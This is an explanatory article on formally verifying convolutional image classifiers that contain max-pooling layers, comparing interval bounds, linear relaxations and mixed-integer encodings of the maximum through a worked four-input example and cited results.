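# Max-pooling in the verification of convolutional networks: exact encodings, linear relaxations and mixed-integer programs

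## What must a verifier prove about a network with max-pooling?

Max-pooling is an operation in convolutional neural networks that replaces each small group of neighbouring values with the largest of them. Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network behaves as specified on every input in some set, not just the inputs that were tested. Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, and the maximum is one of the harder functions to handle in such a proof.

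A convolutional network passes an image through a sequence of layers. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the values under the filter plus a constant. The result is a grid of numbers, the feature map. An activation function then acts on each number separately. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A max-pooling layer often comes next. It divides the feature map into windows, typically 2×2, and passes on only the largest value from each, so that a 24×24 map shrinks to 12×12. For a window with inputs x_1, ..., x_n the pooling unit outputs

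y = max(x_1, ..., x_n),

with n = 4 for a 2×2 window. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

Convolution is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), which is easy for a verifier to handle. ReLU and max-pooling are not affine, but they are piecewise linear. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines the resulting class of networks as those whose input set can be divided into polyhedra so that the whole network is affine on each. Verification is hard because there are very many of these polyhedra.

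### The robustness property

The usual reason to verify a network is the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Attack programs search for such images, but a failed attack proves little because a better one may succeed. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), who introduced a verifier for convolutional networks in *CNN-Cert*, point out that adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked sound when their designers tested them. A proof, by contrast, covers every attack within the stated limits.

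To state the property, fix an image x_0 with true class t, and write f_j(x) for the score of class j on image x. The allowed perturbations form a ball of radius ε around x_0 in an l_p norm. In the l_∞ norm every pixel may move by up to ε; in the l_1 norm the absolute changes may add up to ε; the l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. The network is robust at x_0 with radius ε if

f_t(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ t and every x with ‖x − x_0‖_p ≤ ε.

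The network is robust exactly when, for every rival class j, the difference d_j(x) = f_t(x) − f_j(x) has a positive minimum over the ball. Bunel and colleagues append one more affine layer that computes this difference, so the verifier only has to check whether a single output stays positive. They can also combine all the rival classes into one query, because the smallest difference equals −max_j(−d_j), and a max-pooling unit can compute that maximum. A verification problem can therefore contain a maximum even when the original network has no pooling.

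A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Complete verifiers need an exact encoding of each layer, which is a set of constraints whose solutions are exactly the layer's true input-output pairs. A mixed-integer program is one way to write these constraints. A relaxation takes less computation because it replaces the true pairs with a larger set that contains them and is easier to work with. If d_j is positive over the larger set, it is also positive over the true one, so the property is proved. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the points where d_j is not positive may be ones that the network can never produce. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) counts it as a false negative when the network is robust but the verifier fails to certify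 it.

### Bounding the network from the inside

A relaxation of a pooling window depends on the ranges of the window's inputs. For each input x_i, the verifier needs proven bounds l_i and u_i that enclose x_i under every allowed perturbation. Interval arithmetic is the way to get them that takes the least computation. It starts from the pixel ranges and works forward one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower bound adds the constant, each positive weight times its input's lower bound, and each negative weight times its input's upper bound. The upper bound uses the same formula with the input bounds swapped. For a ReLU, the output bounds are the ReLU of the input bounds. The output of a pooling window lies between the largest l_i and the largest u_i.

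Interval arithmetic is sound, but it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 2], the true class scores 2h + 1 and a rival scores h. The scores then lie in [1, 5] and [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on their difference, and the proof fails. The actual difference is (2h + 1) − h = h + 1, which is at least 1. The interval bound is too low because it uses h = 0 for the true class and h = 2 for the rival.

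Back-substitution repairs much of this. The verifier first gives each ReLU or pooling unit a pair of linear bounds, affine functions of its inputs that lie wholly above and wholly below it over the input bounds. Starting at the output, it then replaces each layer's variables by their linear bounds in terms of the layer before, choosing the upper or the lower one according to the sign of the coefficient, until only pixels remain. Terms in a shared variable cancel along the way. What is left is a single affine function A·x + B of the image, and its maximum over the ball has a closed form, ε‖A‖_q + A·x_0 + B with 1/p + 1/q = 1. (For l_∞ perturbations q is 1, so ‖A‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients.)

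Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, work through a small case with two inputs, a in [−1, 1] and b in [0, 2]. The rival's score is s = p_2 − p_1, where p_1 and p_2 are the outputs of two pooling units. One input to the first unit is q = ReLU(a + b), so p_1 is at least q. The second unit has r = ReLU(2a − 2b) among its inputs, and its linear upper bound is 0.5r + 1. Hence s ≤ −q + 0.5r + 1. The next step back uses q ≥ a + b and r ≤ 0.25(2a − 2b) + 1.5, and collecting terms gives

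s ≤ −0.75a − 1.25b + 1.75,

which is at most 2.5, reached at a = −1, b = 0. The lower bound on the true class's score comes out at −1, so the verifier cannot certify this radius and must try a smaller one.

In this example, plain intervals give a tighter upper bound on s than back-substitution does, because p_2 cannot exceed 2 and p_1, a maximum of ReLU outputs, cannot be negative, so s is at most 2. Back-substitution usually gives tighter bounds in deep networks, where intervals lose more of the connections between values at each layer, but every loose linear bound it passes through loosens its result. A verifier can compute both upper bounds and keep the smaller. At the output, Xiao and colleagues and Boopathy and colleagues both compare a lower bound on the true class's score with a separately computed upper bound on the rival's. This is sound, but it loses any cancellation between the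 two scores, which a final layer computing their difference would keep.

The quality of these bounds matters to complete verifiers too. Bunel and colleagues found that, on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a mixed-integer solver ran much slower with interval bounds than with bounds from a linear relaxation.

### The certified radius

So far ε has been given, but more often we want to know how large it can be. The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size that a given verifier proves safe for it. The literature often calls this the certified lower bound, since it can never exceed the true safe radius.

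No formula directly gives the largest radius that can be certified. Boopathy and colleagues note that every intermediate bound in the network depends on ε, so the output bounds are not linear in ε even though it appears in them as a plain factor. The verifier therefore searches by bisection, running the whole bounding procedure at one radius, then trying a larger radius if the proof succeeds and a smaller one if it fails. Xiao and colleagues start at 0.005, on pixel values scaled to [0, 1], and stop after 15 rounds, when they put the remaining uncertainty at no more than 2^−15. The search may stop short of the largest certifiable radius, but any radius that passes is still sound because it has its own proof.

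Boopathy and colleagues compared certified radii with exact ones on a network small enough for exact computation, a fully connected network with two layers of 20 units trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Averaged over ten images, the smallest l_∞ perturbation that changed the classification was 0.0830. An attack found one at 0.0871, while their own method certified only 0.0371, less than half the exact value. The network has no pooling, so none of this gap comes from relaxing the maximum. Relaxing the ReLUs loses precision, and bounding the two scores separately can too.

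### The price of an exact answer

Even for plain ReLU networks, deciding whether some input violates the property being verified is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Proving robustness means showing that no such input exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued NP-completeness in *Reluplex*, the paper behind an early complete verifier, by translating 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical clauses, into a network. Each clause becomes a unit computing 1 − max(0, 1 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3), which outputs 1 if at least one of the three literals is 1 and 0 if none is. An input that makes every clause unit output 1 is then a satisfying assignment.

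In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) show that the gadget meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 in the original hardness proof also allows every value in between. They replace it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also supply a missing step in the other half of the proof and show that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

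Their proof of membership in NP is the more useful part for max-pooling. Once the active linear piece of each non-linear unit has been guessed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is therefore hard only because of the choice of pieces, and it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of non-linear units is bounded. Katz and colleagues similarly note that a naive solver may have to split a problem with n ReLUs into 2^n cases. Max-pooling has the same difficulty, because a ReLU is itself a maximum of two values, one of which is zero.

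### Why the maximum is harder than a ReLU

A max-pooling unit with n inputs has n cases, one for each input that could be the largest, whereas a ReLU has two. A 24×24 feature map pooled in 2×2 windows has 144 windows, which gives 4^144 conceivable combinations of cases, compared with 2^144 for the same number of ReLUs. Most of these combinations never occur, but the verifier has to rule them out.

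Max-pooling is also geometrically harder to bound than ReLU. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) represent each unit by its graph, the set of all its input-output pairs. The graph of a ReLU is a bent line in the plane. When the input ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the tightest convex set around that line is a triangle, whose top edge is the best linear upper bound. The graph of a maximum over n inputs is a surface in n + 1 dimensions. For a 2×2 window, it has four flat pieces in five-dimensional space. The tightest convex set around this surface can have many upper faces, and then no single linear upper bound is best everywhere. Xiao and colleagues observe that most incomplete verifiers concentrated on functions of one variable, such as ReLU and the sigmoid, and left max-pooling aside.

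An input x_i is dominant if its lower bound l_i is at least the upper bound of every other input in the window. The unit then reduces to y = x_i, and pooling loses no precision. Even without a dominant input, the verifier can drop x_i if its upper bound u_i is below the largest lower bound in the window, because x_i can never be the maximum. When only the input bounds are known, these comparisons are enough to determine whether an input is always or never the maximum. Anderson and colleagues describe a stronger test for windows whose inputs are affine functions of earlier variables. It uses a linear program to find the largest margin by which one candidate can exceed all the others, and discards the candidate if that margin is not positive.

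The number of easy windows depends on ε. At ε = 0, each input's lower and upper bounds are equal, so every window has a dominant input, except where there are ties. As ε grows, the ranges widen and overlap, and more windows have no dominant input.

### An example window

One contested window is enough to compare encodings of the maximum:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
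| x_1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| x_2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x_3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x_4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The largest lower bound is 1 and the largest upper bound is 5, so the output lies in [1, 5]. No input dominates, because x_2 has the largest lower bound and x_1 can exceed it. If x_1 ranged over [3, 5] instead, it would dominate and the output would always equal x_1. Since x_4 is at most 0.5 and x_2 is at least 1, x_4 is never the maximum and can be removed, which leaves three inputs.

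The measure of precision is the highest y that an encoding allows at the midpoint (2.5, 2, 1). The true maximum there is 2.5, but interval arithmetic allows values up to 5. Only the upper bound is imprecise, because the constraints y ≥ x_1, y ≥ x_2 and y ≥ x_3 already force y to be at least 2.5.

No convex relaxation of the window can lower the upper bound on y at the midpoint to 2.5. The midpoint (2.5, 2, 1) is the average of the inputs (5, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1), whose maxima are 5 and 3. A convex set that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so every convex relaxation must allow y = 4.0, the average of the two maxima, at the midpoint.

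It does not have to allow more, because Xiao and colleagues' upper bound for this window, 3 + 0.4x_1, equals 4.0 at the midpoint and is never below the maximum. The bound is always at least 3, which covers x_2 and x_3, and it is at least x_1 as long as x_1 does not exceed 5. The concave envelope, which is the lowest concave function at or above the maximum over the input bounds, therefore equals 4.0 at the midpoint.

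The bound 3 + 0.4x_1 gives 4.0 at the midpoint, but it is not the best bound everywhere. At the corner (0, 1, 0) it gives 3, while the true maximum is 1. The function x_1 + x_2 + x_3 is also a sound upper bound and is exact at that corner, but at the midpoint it gives 5.5, which is looser than the interval bound.

The limit of 4.0 also holds only for a relaxation that uses nothing but this window's input bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) identifies a similar limit for whole networks, where no verifier that applies convex relaxations layer by layer can be tighter than the best relaxation in that family. Getting below 4.0 takes extra information. If x_1 and x_2 depend on the same pixels and tend to rise together, the network may never produce the point (0, 3, 1), and a method that accounts for this can get below 4.0. A method that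 splits the window into cases by which input is largest can do so too.

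## How is the maximum written exactly as a mixed-integer program?

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and verifiers need only the values 0 and 1. For a fixed winning input, a max-pooling unit is an affine function, so linear constraints can describe the unit with a few 0-1 variables that record the winner. The rest of the network fits the same format. Convolutions are linear equations, each ReLU takes one 0-1 variable, and an l_∞ ball is a lower and an upper bound on every pixel. A general-purpose solver then minimises the score difference d_j subject to these constraints. If the minimum is negative, the image that attains it is a counterexample.

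### The standard encoding

Let u_max be the largest upper bound in the window. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, replace y = max(x_1, ..., x_n) with these constraints:

y ≥ x_i for every i,

y ≤ x_i + (u_max − l_i)(1 − δ_i) for every i,

δ_1 + ... + δ_n = 1, with each δ_i equal to 0 or 1.

The second line is a big-M constraint, an inequality that a 0-1 variable switches off by adding a large enough constant, here u_max − l_i. Because the δ_i sum to 1, exactly one of them is 1, say δ_k. The second line then gives y ≤ x_k and the first gives y ≥ x_k, so y = x_k. The first line also requires y to be at least as large as every other input, so x_k must be the largest.

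For the other inputs δ_i is 0, and the second line becomes y ≤ x_i + u_max − l_i. Since x_i is at least l_i, the right-hand side is at least u_max, which y cannot exceed, so the constraint has no effect. Conversely, for any input values within the bounds, setting δ_k = 1 for a largest input x_k, the other δ variables to 0 and y = x_k satisfies every constraint. The values of the inputs and y that the constraints allow are therefore exactly the true input-output pairs. When two inputs tie for the maximum, either of their δ variables may be 1, and y is the same in both cases.

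After x_4 is removed, the midpoint of the example window is (2.5, 2, 1). At this point, setting δ_1 = 1 gives y = 2.5. Setting δ_2 = 1 would require both y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 2.5, which is impossible, and δ_3 = 1 fails in the same way.

The proof requires correct input bounds. If an allowed perturbation could push x_i below l_i, the constraint that should be inactive could exclude real behaviour of the network, making the verifier unsound.

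### Smaller constants and fewer inputs

Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, make the program smaller and tighter. They first remove the inputs that can never win, such as x_4 in the example. For the inputs that remain they write

y ≤ x_i + (u_max,−i − l_i)(1 − δ_i),

where u_max,−i is the largest upper bound among the *other* inputs. This is valid because δ_i = 0 means that some other input supplies the maximum, and y then cannot exceed the largest value those inputs can reach.

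In most windows the change affects only the constant for the input with the highest upper bound. In the example, x_1 has upper bound 5, but the other inputs reach at most 3, so its constant falls from 5 to 3. The constants for x_2 and x_3 stay at 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 0 = 5. If only the input bounds are known, 3 is the smallest valid constant for x_1, because when x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 3 the output is 3, and a smaller constant would exclude this case.

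An expanded version of the paper also describes how to skip unnecessary computation for inputs that cannot be the maximum. The verifier bounds every input in the window with interval arithmetic, then uses two progressively slower procedures, a linear program over the preceding layers and a mixed-integer program over them. Whenever an input's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, the verifier drops that input and computes no more bounds for it. In the example, interval arithmetic rules out x_4, so the slower procedures run on three inputs instead of four.

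### Indicator constraints and pairwise maxima

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, leave out the constants altogether. They keep one 0-1 variable per input, with the variables summing to 1, and write the upper constraints as logical implications:

if δ_i = 1, then y ≤ x_i.

Modern solvers accept such indicator constraints directly, so the modeller does not have to work out big-M constants. Good bounds are still needed, because the solver converts many indicator constraints into big-M constraints internally. Fischetti and Jo warn that indicator constraints tend to produce very hard instances.

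Mixed-integer encodings of max-pooling go back at least to May 2017. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) split a four-input maximum into three pairwise ones, max(max(x_1, x_2), max(x_3, x_4)), and encode each pair with big-M constraints and three 0-1 variables. This takes nine 0-1 variables per 2×2 window, compared with four in the standard encoding. They did not introduce the n-way encoding above. A different pairwise construction turns the maximum into ReLUs. *Evaluation of Neural Networks for Image Recognition Applications* (2018) also uses 0-1 activation variables for pooling, in a program that generates adversarial images.

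*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) gives an encoding that uses fewer 0-1 variables than inputs. The number of variables grows only logarithmically with the window size. A four-input window needs two, because two variables have four joint settings (00, 01, 10 and 11), one for each input.

### What the LP relaxation allows

All of these encodings are exact, so they have the same solutions. They differ in their LP relaxation, the linear program obtained by letting the 0-1 variables take any value from 0 to 1. The solver starts from this relaxation because linear programs are far easier to solve than mixed-integer programs.

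To see how high the relaxation lets y rise, write M_i for the constant in the i-th big-M constraint and rearrange it as

δ_i ≤ 1 − (y − x_i)/M_i.

The δ_i must still sum to 1, so a value of y is possible only if the right-hand sides add up to at least 1. At the midpoint the standard constants are 5, 4 and 5, which gives

(7.5 − y)/5 + (6 − y)/4 + (6 − y)/5 ≥ 1.

The left-hand side is 4.2 − 0.65y, so y can be at most 3.2/0.65, or about 4.92. The solver reaches this value with δ_1 ≈ 0.515, δ_2 ≈ 0.269 and δ_3 ≈ 0.215. Because these values are fractional, no input is selected as the maximum and each constraint is only partly enforced, which lets y rise well above all three inputs.

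Tjeng and Tedrake's constants are 3, 4 and 5. Only the first term changes:

(5.5 − y)/3 + (6 − y)/4 + (6 − y)/5 ≥ 1,

which gives y ≤ 4.51. The standard constants improve on the interval bound of 5 by less than 0.1, while changing one constant closes about half of the distance from 5 to 4.0, the limit for any convex relaxation of this window. Anderson and colleagues' stronger constraints go after the rest.

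Dropping x_4 matters here too, even though it does not change the exact solutions. If x_4 is kept, the solver can assign a fraction of δ to it, although x_4 can never be the maximum. With x_4 at its midpoint value of 0.25 and a constant of 5, the left-hand side gains a term (5.25 − y)/5. The limit then rises from 4.92 to exactly 5 with the standard constants, which is no better than the interval bound, and from 4.51 to 4.66 with Tjeng and Tedrake's.

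Needlessly large constants M_i loosen the relaxation. If every M_i equals M, y can reach the average of the inputs plus M(n − 1)/n, unless a separate bound on y prevents this. Cheng and colleagues used M = 10,000 as a naive baseline in their experiments. In the example window, that value would allow y ≈ 6,669 at a point where the maximum is 2.5.

Using fewer binary variables can also loosen the linear relaxation. One simple way to handle four inputs with two binary variables is to give each input a two-bit code and loosen its constraint by M_i times the number of positions in which (δ_1, δ_2) differs from that code. The linear relaxation allows δ_1 = δ_2 = ½, where this number is 1 for every code, so every constraint is loosened by its full M_i. In the four-input example window, with Tjeng and Tedrake's constants, y could then reach 5.25, above the interval bound.

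### Why a loose relaxation means more branching

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound. The solver first minimises d_j over the LP relaxation of the whole network. If this minimum is positive, the proof is finished without any case split. Otherwise the solver picks a 0-1 variable with a fractional value, fixes it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and solves the LP relaxation of each. It discards a subproblem if its minimum is positive or its constraints have no solution, and otherwise splits it again.

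Suppose the inputs to the example window are held at the midpoint and the rest of the network is safe as long as y stays below 4.6. Tjeng and Tedrake's constants limit y to 4.51, so the first linear program proves safety. The standard constants allow 4.92, so the solver has to branch. Setting δ_1 = 1 gives y = 2.5. Setting δ_1 = 0 gives δ_2 + δ_3 = 1, and the same arithmetic as before yields y ≤ 3.78. Both subproblems are safe, but the solver has needed three linear programs instead of one.

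Suppose instead that the network is safe only when y is below 3. The solver must now branch with either set of constants, and with the standard constants it must split the δ_1 = 0 case again. Both new cases, δ_2 = 1 and δ_3 = 1, contradict y ≥ 2.5, which leaves y = 2.5 as the only possibility.

In a full network the inputs also vary, and the slack in one window adds to the slack in later layers. If splitting one window is not enough to make the minimum positive, the solver splits another within each remaining case, and the number of cases can double each time. A tighter relaxation helps because the solver can discard cases before splitting them further.

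Fischetti and Jo point out that fixing the network's input fixes every other continuous variable, so running the network on any allowed image gives a full solution of the network constraints. This makes it easier for the solver to look for counterexamples, because a gradient-based attack can supply candidates. The solver then needs branching mostly to prove that nothing worse exists.

### How input bounds set the size of the program

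A 24×24 feature map with 8 channels, pooled in 2×2 windows, has 12 × 12 × 8 = 1,152 windows, so the standard encoding needs 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 0-1 variables. The sum constraint determines one variable per window from the others, so only 3,456 are independent. A layer of the same size as the feature map also has 4,608 ReLUs, so pooling can double the number of 0-1 variables. Cheng and colleagues' pairwise encoding would need 10,368 variables and the logarithmic encoding 2,304.

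These are the counts before the verifier drops any input. How many inputs remain depends on their bounds. Suppose the four inputs of a window have the values 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.25 on the unperturbed image, and each can move up or down by at most w. The verifier keeps an input only if its unperturbed value is within 2w of the largest. The table assumes that all 1,152 windows have these input values and uses Tjeng and Tedrake's constants. Its last column gives the highest y that the LP relaxation allows when the inputs have their unperturbed values and y must also respect its interval bound.

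| w | Inputs left per window | 0-1 variables in the layer | Constants | Highest y (true maximum 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | none | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,304 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 3,456 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4,608 | 1.9, 2.9, 3.9, 4.65 | 3.7 |

At w = 0.2 the first input is dominant, so the layer needs no 0-1 variables. As the ranges widen, the program gains variables and its constants grow, so the solver has more variables to branch on and a weaker relaxation for pruning branches. In the last two rows the big-M constraints alone would allow 3.51 and 3.96, so the relaxation's upper bound comes entirely from the interval bound on y. A real layer mixes windows of all these kinds, and a larger ε makes more of them resemble the lower rows of the table.

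Better bounds have the same effect as a smaller ε, and they often justify a lot of preprocessing. To tighten the bounds for each unit, Fischetti and Jo delete the rest of its layer and all later layers, then solve small mixed-integer programs for the unit's minimum and maximum values. They compared the tightened bounds with those the solver derives on its own, using ReLU networks that classify MNIST digits. With 54 hidden units and a limit of 300 seconds, the solver finished 24% of the instances with its own bounds and 98% with the tightened ones. The average number of branching nodes fell from 282,694 to 68,563, and the average time from 263 to 44 seconds. The tightening ran beforehand, with up to five minutes for each bound.

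Interval bounds do not always speed up solving. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on ReLU networks, replacing M = 10,000 with constants from interval arithmetic cut the solving time of one MNIST instance from 478 to 187 seconds but raised another's from 517 to 764. A likely reason is that the solver already propagates simple bounds itself, so interval arithmetic adds little. Cheng and colleagues got larger speedups when they computed bounds by solving small programs over several preceding layers and also told the solver to branch on early layers first. The instance that had taken 764 seconds then took 41, and another that had timed out after an hour took 66.

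Verification time seems to depend more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and Tedrake report two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, tested at an l_∞ radius of 0.1. The first, trained with a method that optimises a provable bound, had an average of 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The second, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs, but only 312 were undecided, and it took 46 seconds. The same should hold for pooling windows, since a window with a dominant input adds no work for the solver, but these experiments did not test this.

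### Experiments with and without pooling layers

Bunel and colleagues ran a mixed-integer encoding on a network with max-pooling from the CollisionDetection benchmark. The network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has six inputs, a layer of 40 hidden units, a max-pooling layer, a layer of 19 hidden units and two outputs. The benchmark comes from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced Planet, a verifier that handles max-pooling units directly by combining a satisfiability solver with linear programming.

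The benchmark has 500 properties, and the perturbation radius varies between them. Each property comes from a binary search for the size of the region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same, so some properties lie very close to the boundary between true and false. Bunel and colleagues ran Gurobi, a commercial solver, on one processor core with a two-hour limit per property. They took the input bounds from Planet's linear relaxation. Most of the verifiers they compared solved every property in about 10 seconds, and the mixed-integer program was among the fastest.

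The same benchmark exposed a numerical weakness of big-M constraints. Three variants of the program searched only for a solution in which the network's output was not positive, and they sometimes returned counterexamples that failed when checked on the real network. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to the large constants, which magnify the error when a solver accepts a 0-1 variable that is only within a small tolerance of a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and a constant of 10,000, a constraint that should be fully on can be off by 0.1. These variants stopped at the first solution with an output of zero, where even a tiny error changes the verdict. The variant that minimised the output, and stopped only on reaching a negative value, solved all 500 properties. In their later paper, Bunel and colleagues found that minimising also fixed a version that passed the network's non-linear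 constraints directly to Gurobi.

The six-input network is a weak test of an encoding meant for images, because it has no convolutions and its pooling layer has far fewer than the 1,152 windows counted above. The results confirm that the encoding works in practice, but the times are a poor guide to how long verifying a convolutional classifier would take.

The other papers that supply the main formulas tested them on ReLU networks only:

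- Tjeng and Tedrake give the max-pooling encoding and prove it correct, but the networks they describe have ReLUs and no pooling layers. Using Gurobi, they verified convolutional classifiers and a residual network with 107,496 units for the CIFAR-10 image dataset. On the residual network, at a radius of 8/255, the average time was 15 seconds, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of the images.
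- Fischetti and Jo give the indicator version, but ran CPLEX, another commercial solver, only on fully connected ReLU networks with up to 70 hidden units in their main comparison. They report that somewhat larger networks took an hour or more.
- Cheng and colleagues also used CPLEX. They describe their test networks by the number of neurons in the hidden layers and report no pooling.

Exact encodings can handle very large networks, such as the residual network, when nearly all of the non-linear units are already decided. Only about 1,900 of that network's 107,496 units were undecided on an average image, and it had been trained to be easy to verify. A max-pooling network would need similarly favourable input bounds. The relaxation is also looser for a contested window than for a ReLU. Tjeng and Tedrake's LP relaxation of a single ReLU is the tightest convex set that the input bounds permit,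 but their relaxation of the example window allows y to exceed the corresponding limit by about half a unit.

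## How tight can an exact encoding be made?

With Tjeng and Tedrake's constants, y can reach 4.51 at the midpoint of the example window, while the best convex relaxation limits it to 4.0. Anderson and colleagues derived linear constraints that remove this slack. They use the same 0-1 variables as the standard encoding and apply to any maximum of affine functions, so they cover ReLU as well as max-pooling.

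### Sharp, hereditarily sharp and ideal encodings

The LP relaxation of an encoding is a set of values for the inputs, the output y and the variables δ_i. Ignoring the δ_i leaves a set of input-output pairs. The encoding is *sharp* if this set is the convex hull of the true pairs, the smallest convex set that contains them. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, the hull of a single unit lies between the highest convex function that never exceeds the unit's output and the concave envelope. The maximum is convex, so a sharp encoding keeps y between the true maximum and the concave envelope. At the midpoint of the example window, these bounds are 2.5 and 4.0.

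Sharpness describes only the first linear program, before the solver branches. The standard encoding becomes sharp if we add every inequality in x and y that bounds the convex hull, such as y ≤ 3 + 0.4x_1. But these inequalities do not involve the δ_i, so they stay the same when the solver fixes one of the δ_i. After the solver sets δ_1 = 0, y can still reach 3.78 at the midpoint. A *hereditarily sharp* encoding stays sharp whichever of the δ_i the solver fixes at 0 or 1. With such an encoding, setting δ_1 = 0 lowers the limit on y at the midpoint to 2.5.

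An encoding is *ideal* if every δ_i is 0 or 1 at every corner of its LP relaxation. A linear program with a bounded feasible set always has an optimal solution at a corner, and the simplex method returns one. If a mixed-integer program contained only one ideally encoded unit, every δ_i would therefore be 0 or 1 in the simplex solution of its first linear program, and the solver would never branch. Every ideal encoding is sharp, but a sharp encoding need not be ideal.

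### A separate constant for each possible winner

Anderson and colleagues consider d affine functions f_1, ..., f_d of variables v_1, ..., v_m, where each v_j ranges over an interval [L_j, U_j]. Their Proposition 10 starts with an improved big-M encoding of y = max(f_1(v), ..., f_d(v)). Up to a rearrangement that uses the fact that the δ_k sum to 1, its constraints are

y ≥ f_i(v) for every i,

y ≤ f_i(v) + Σ_{k≠i} D_ik δ_k for every i,

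where D_ik is the largest value of f_k(v) − f_i(v) over the box. If δ_k = 1, then y = f_k(v), and this exceeds f_i(v) by at most D_ik.

The version for a pooling window is a derivation, since the proposition covers general affine functions. Take the window inputs themselves as the variables and set f_i(x) = x_i. The largest value of x_k − x_i is u_k − l_i, so the upper constraints become

y ≤ x_i + Σ_{k≠i} (u_k − l_i) δ_k.

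Tjeng and Tedrake use one constant for x_i whichever other input is the maximum, so the constant must be large enough for the one with the highest upper bound. Here the constant depends on which input is the maximum. In the example window, x_1 exceeds x_2 by at most 4, but x_3 exceeds x_2 by at most 1.

At the midpoint (2.5, 2, 1) the three constraints are

y ≤ 2.5 + 3δ_2 + 2δ_3,

y ≤ 2 + 4δ_1 + δ_3,

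y ≤ 1 + 5δ_1 + 3δ_2.

Adding 4/7 of the first inequality to 3/7 of the second gives y ≤ (16 + 12δ_1 + 12δ_2 + 11δ_3)/7. The δ_i sum to 1, so the right-hand side is at most 28/7 = 4.0, and setting δ_1 = δ_2 = ½ attains this bound. The bound equals the value of the concave envelope.

The improved constants also make it less important to drop x_4 beforehand. If x_4 stays in the window, its constant in the constraint for x_2 is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Setting δ_4 = 1 would then require y ≤ x_2 − 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ x_2, so the encoding rules out x_4 as the maximum. The limit at the midpoint stays at 4.0, whereas it rises with Tjeng and Tedrake's constants.

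### The subset inequalities

The improved big-M constraints reach the envelope at the midpoint but not everywhere. At the corner (0, 1, 0) the true maximum is 1, and so is the envelope, yet these constraints allow y = 15/7, or about 2.14. Proposition 10 closes the remaining gaps with a larger family of inequalities. Write f_k(v) = Σ_j w_kj v_j + b_k, and let c assign one of the d functions to each variable v_j. Every such assignment gives the inequality

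y ≤ Σ_j [ w_{c(j)j} v_j + Σ_k max{(w_kj − w_{c(j)j}) L_j, (w_kj − w_{c(j)j}) U_j} δ_k ] + Σ_k b_k δ_k.

If f_k is the largest function, the maximum inside the sum is the most that v_j can add when f_k's coefficient replaces that of the assigned function. Assigning the same function f_i to every variable recovers the improved big-M constraint for f_i.

For a 2×2 window there are 4^4 = 256 assignments, but most of them coincide. The input x_i has coefficient 1 in the function f_i and 0 in the other three, so all that matters is whether c assigns f_i to x_i. Let S be the set of inputs for which it does. The family then reduces to

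y ≤ Σ_{i in S} (x_i − l_i(1 − δ_i)) + Σ_{i not in S} u_i δ_i for every subset S,

which is 16 inequalities for four inputs. This reduction is again a derivation from the general result. A direct check confirms that the inequalities are valid. Suppose δ_k = 1. The term for k is then x_k or u_k, so it is at least y. Every other term is x_i − l_i or 0, and neither can be negative.

The empty set gives y ≤ Σ u_i δ_i, so y cannot exceed the winner's upper bound. Sets with one member give the improved big-M constraints. If S contains all three inputs of the example window, the inequality is

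y ≤ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 1 + δ_2,

and since δ_2 is at most 1, it implies the bound y ≤ x_1 + x_2 + x_3, which is exact at the corner (0, 1, 0).

The table compares the encodings of the example window with x_4 removed. Each entry is the highest y that the LP relaxation allows.

| Encoding | Midpoint | Midpoint with δ_1 = 0 | Corner (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constants | 4.92 | 3.78 | 3.46 |
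| Tjeng and Tedrake's constants | 4.51 | 3.78 | 2.87 |
| Improved big-M | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.14 |
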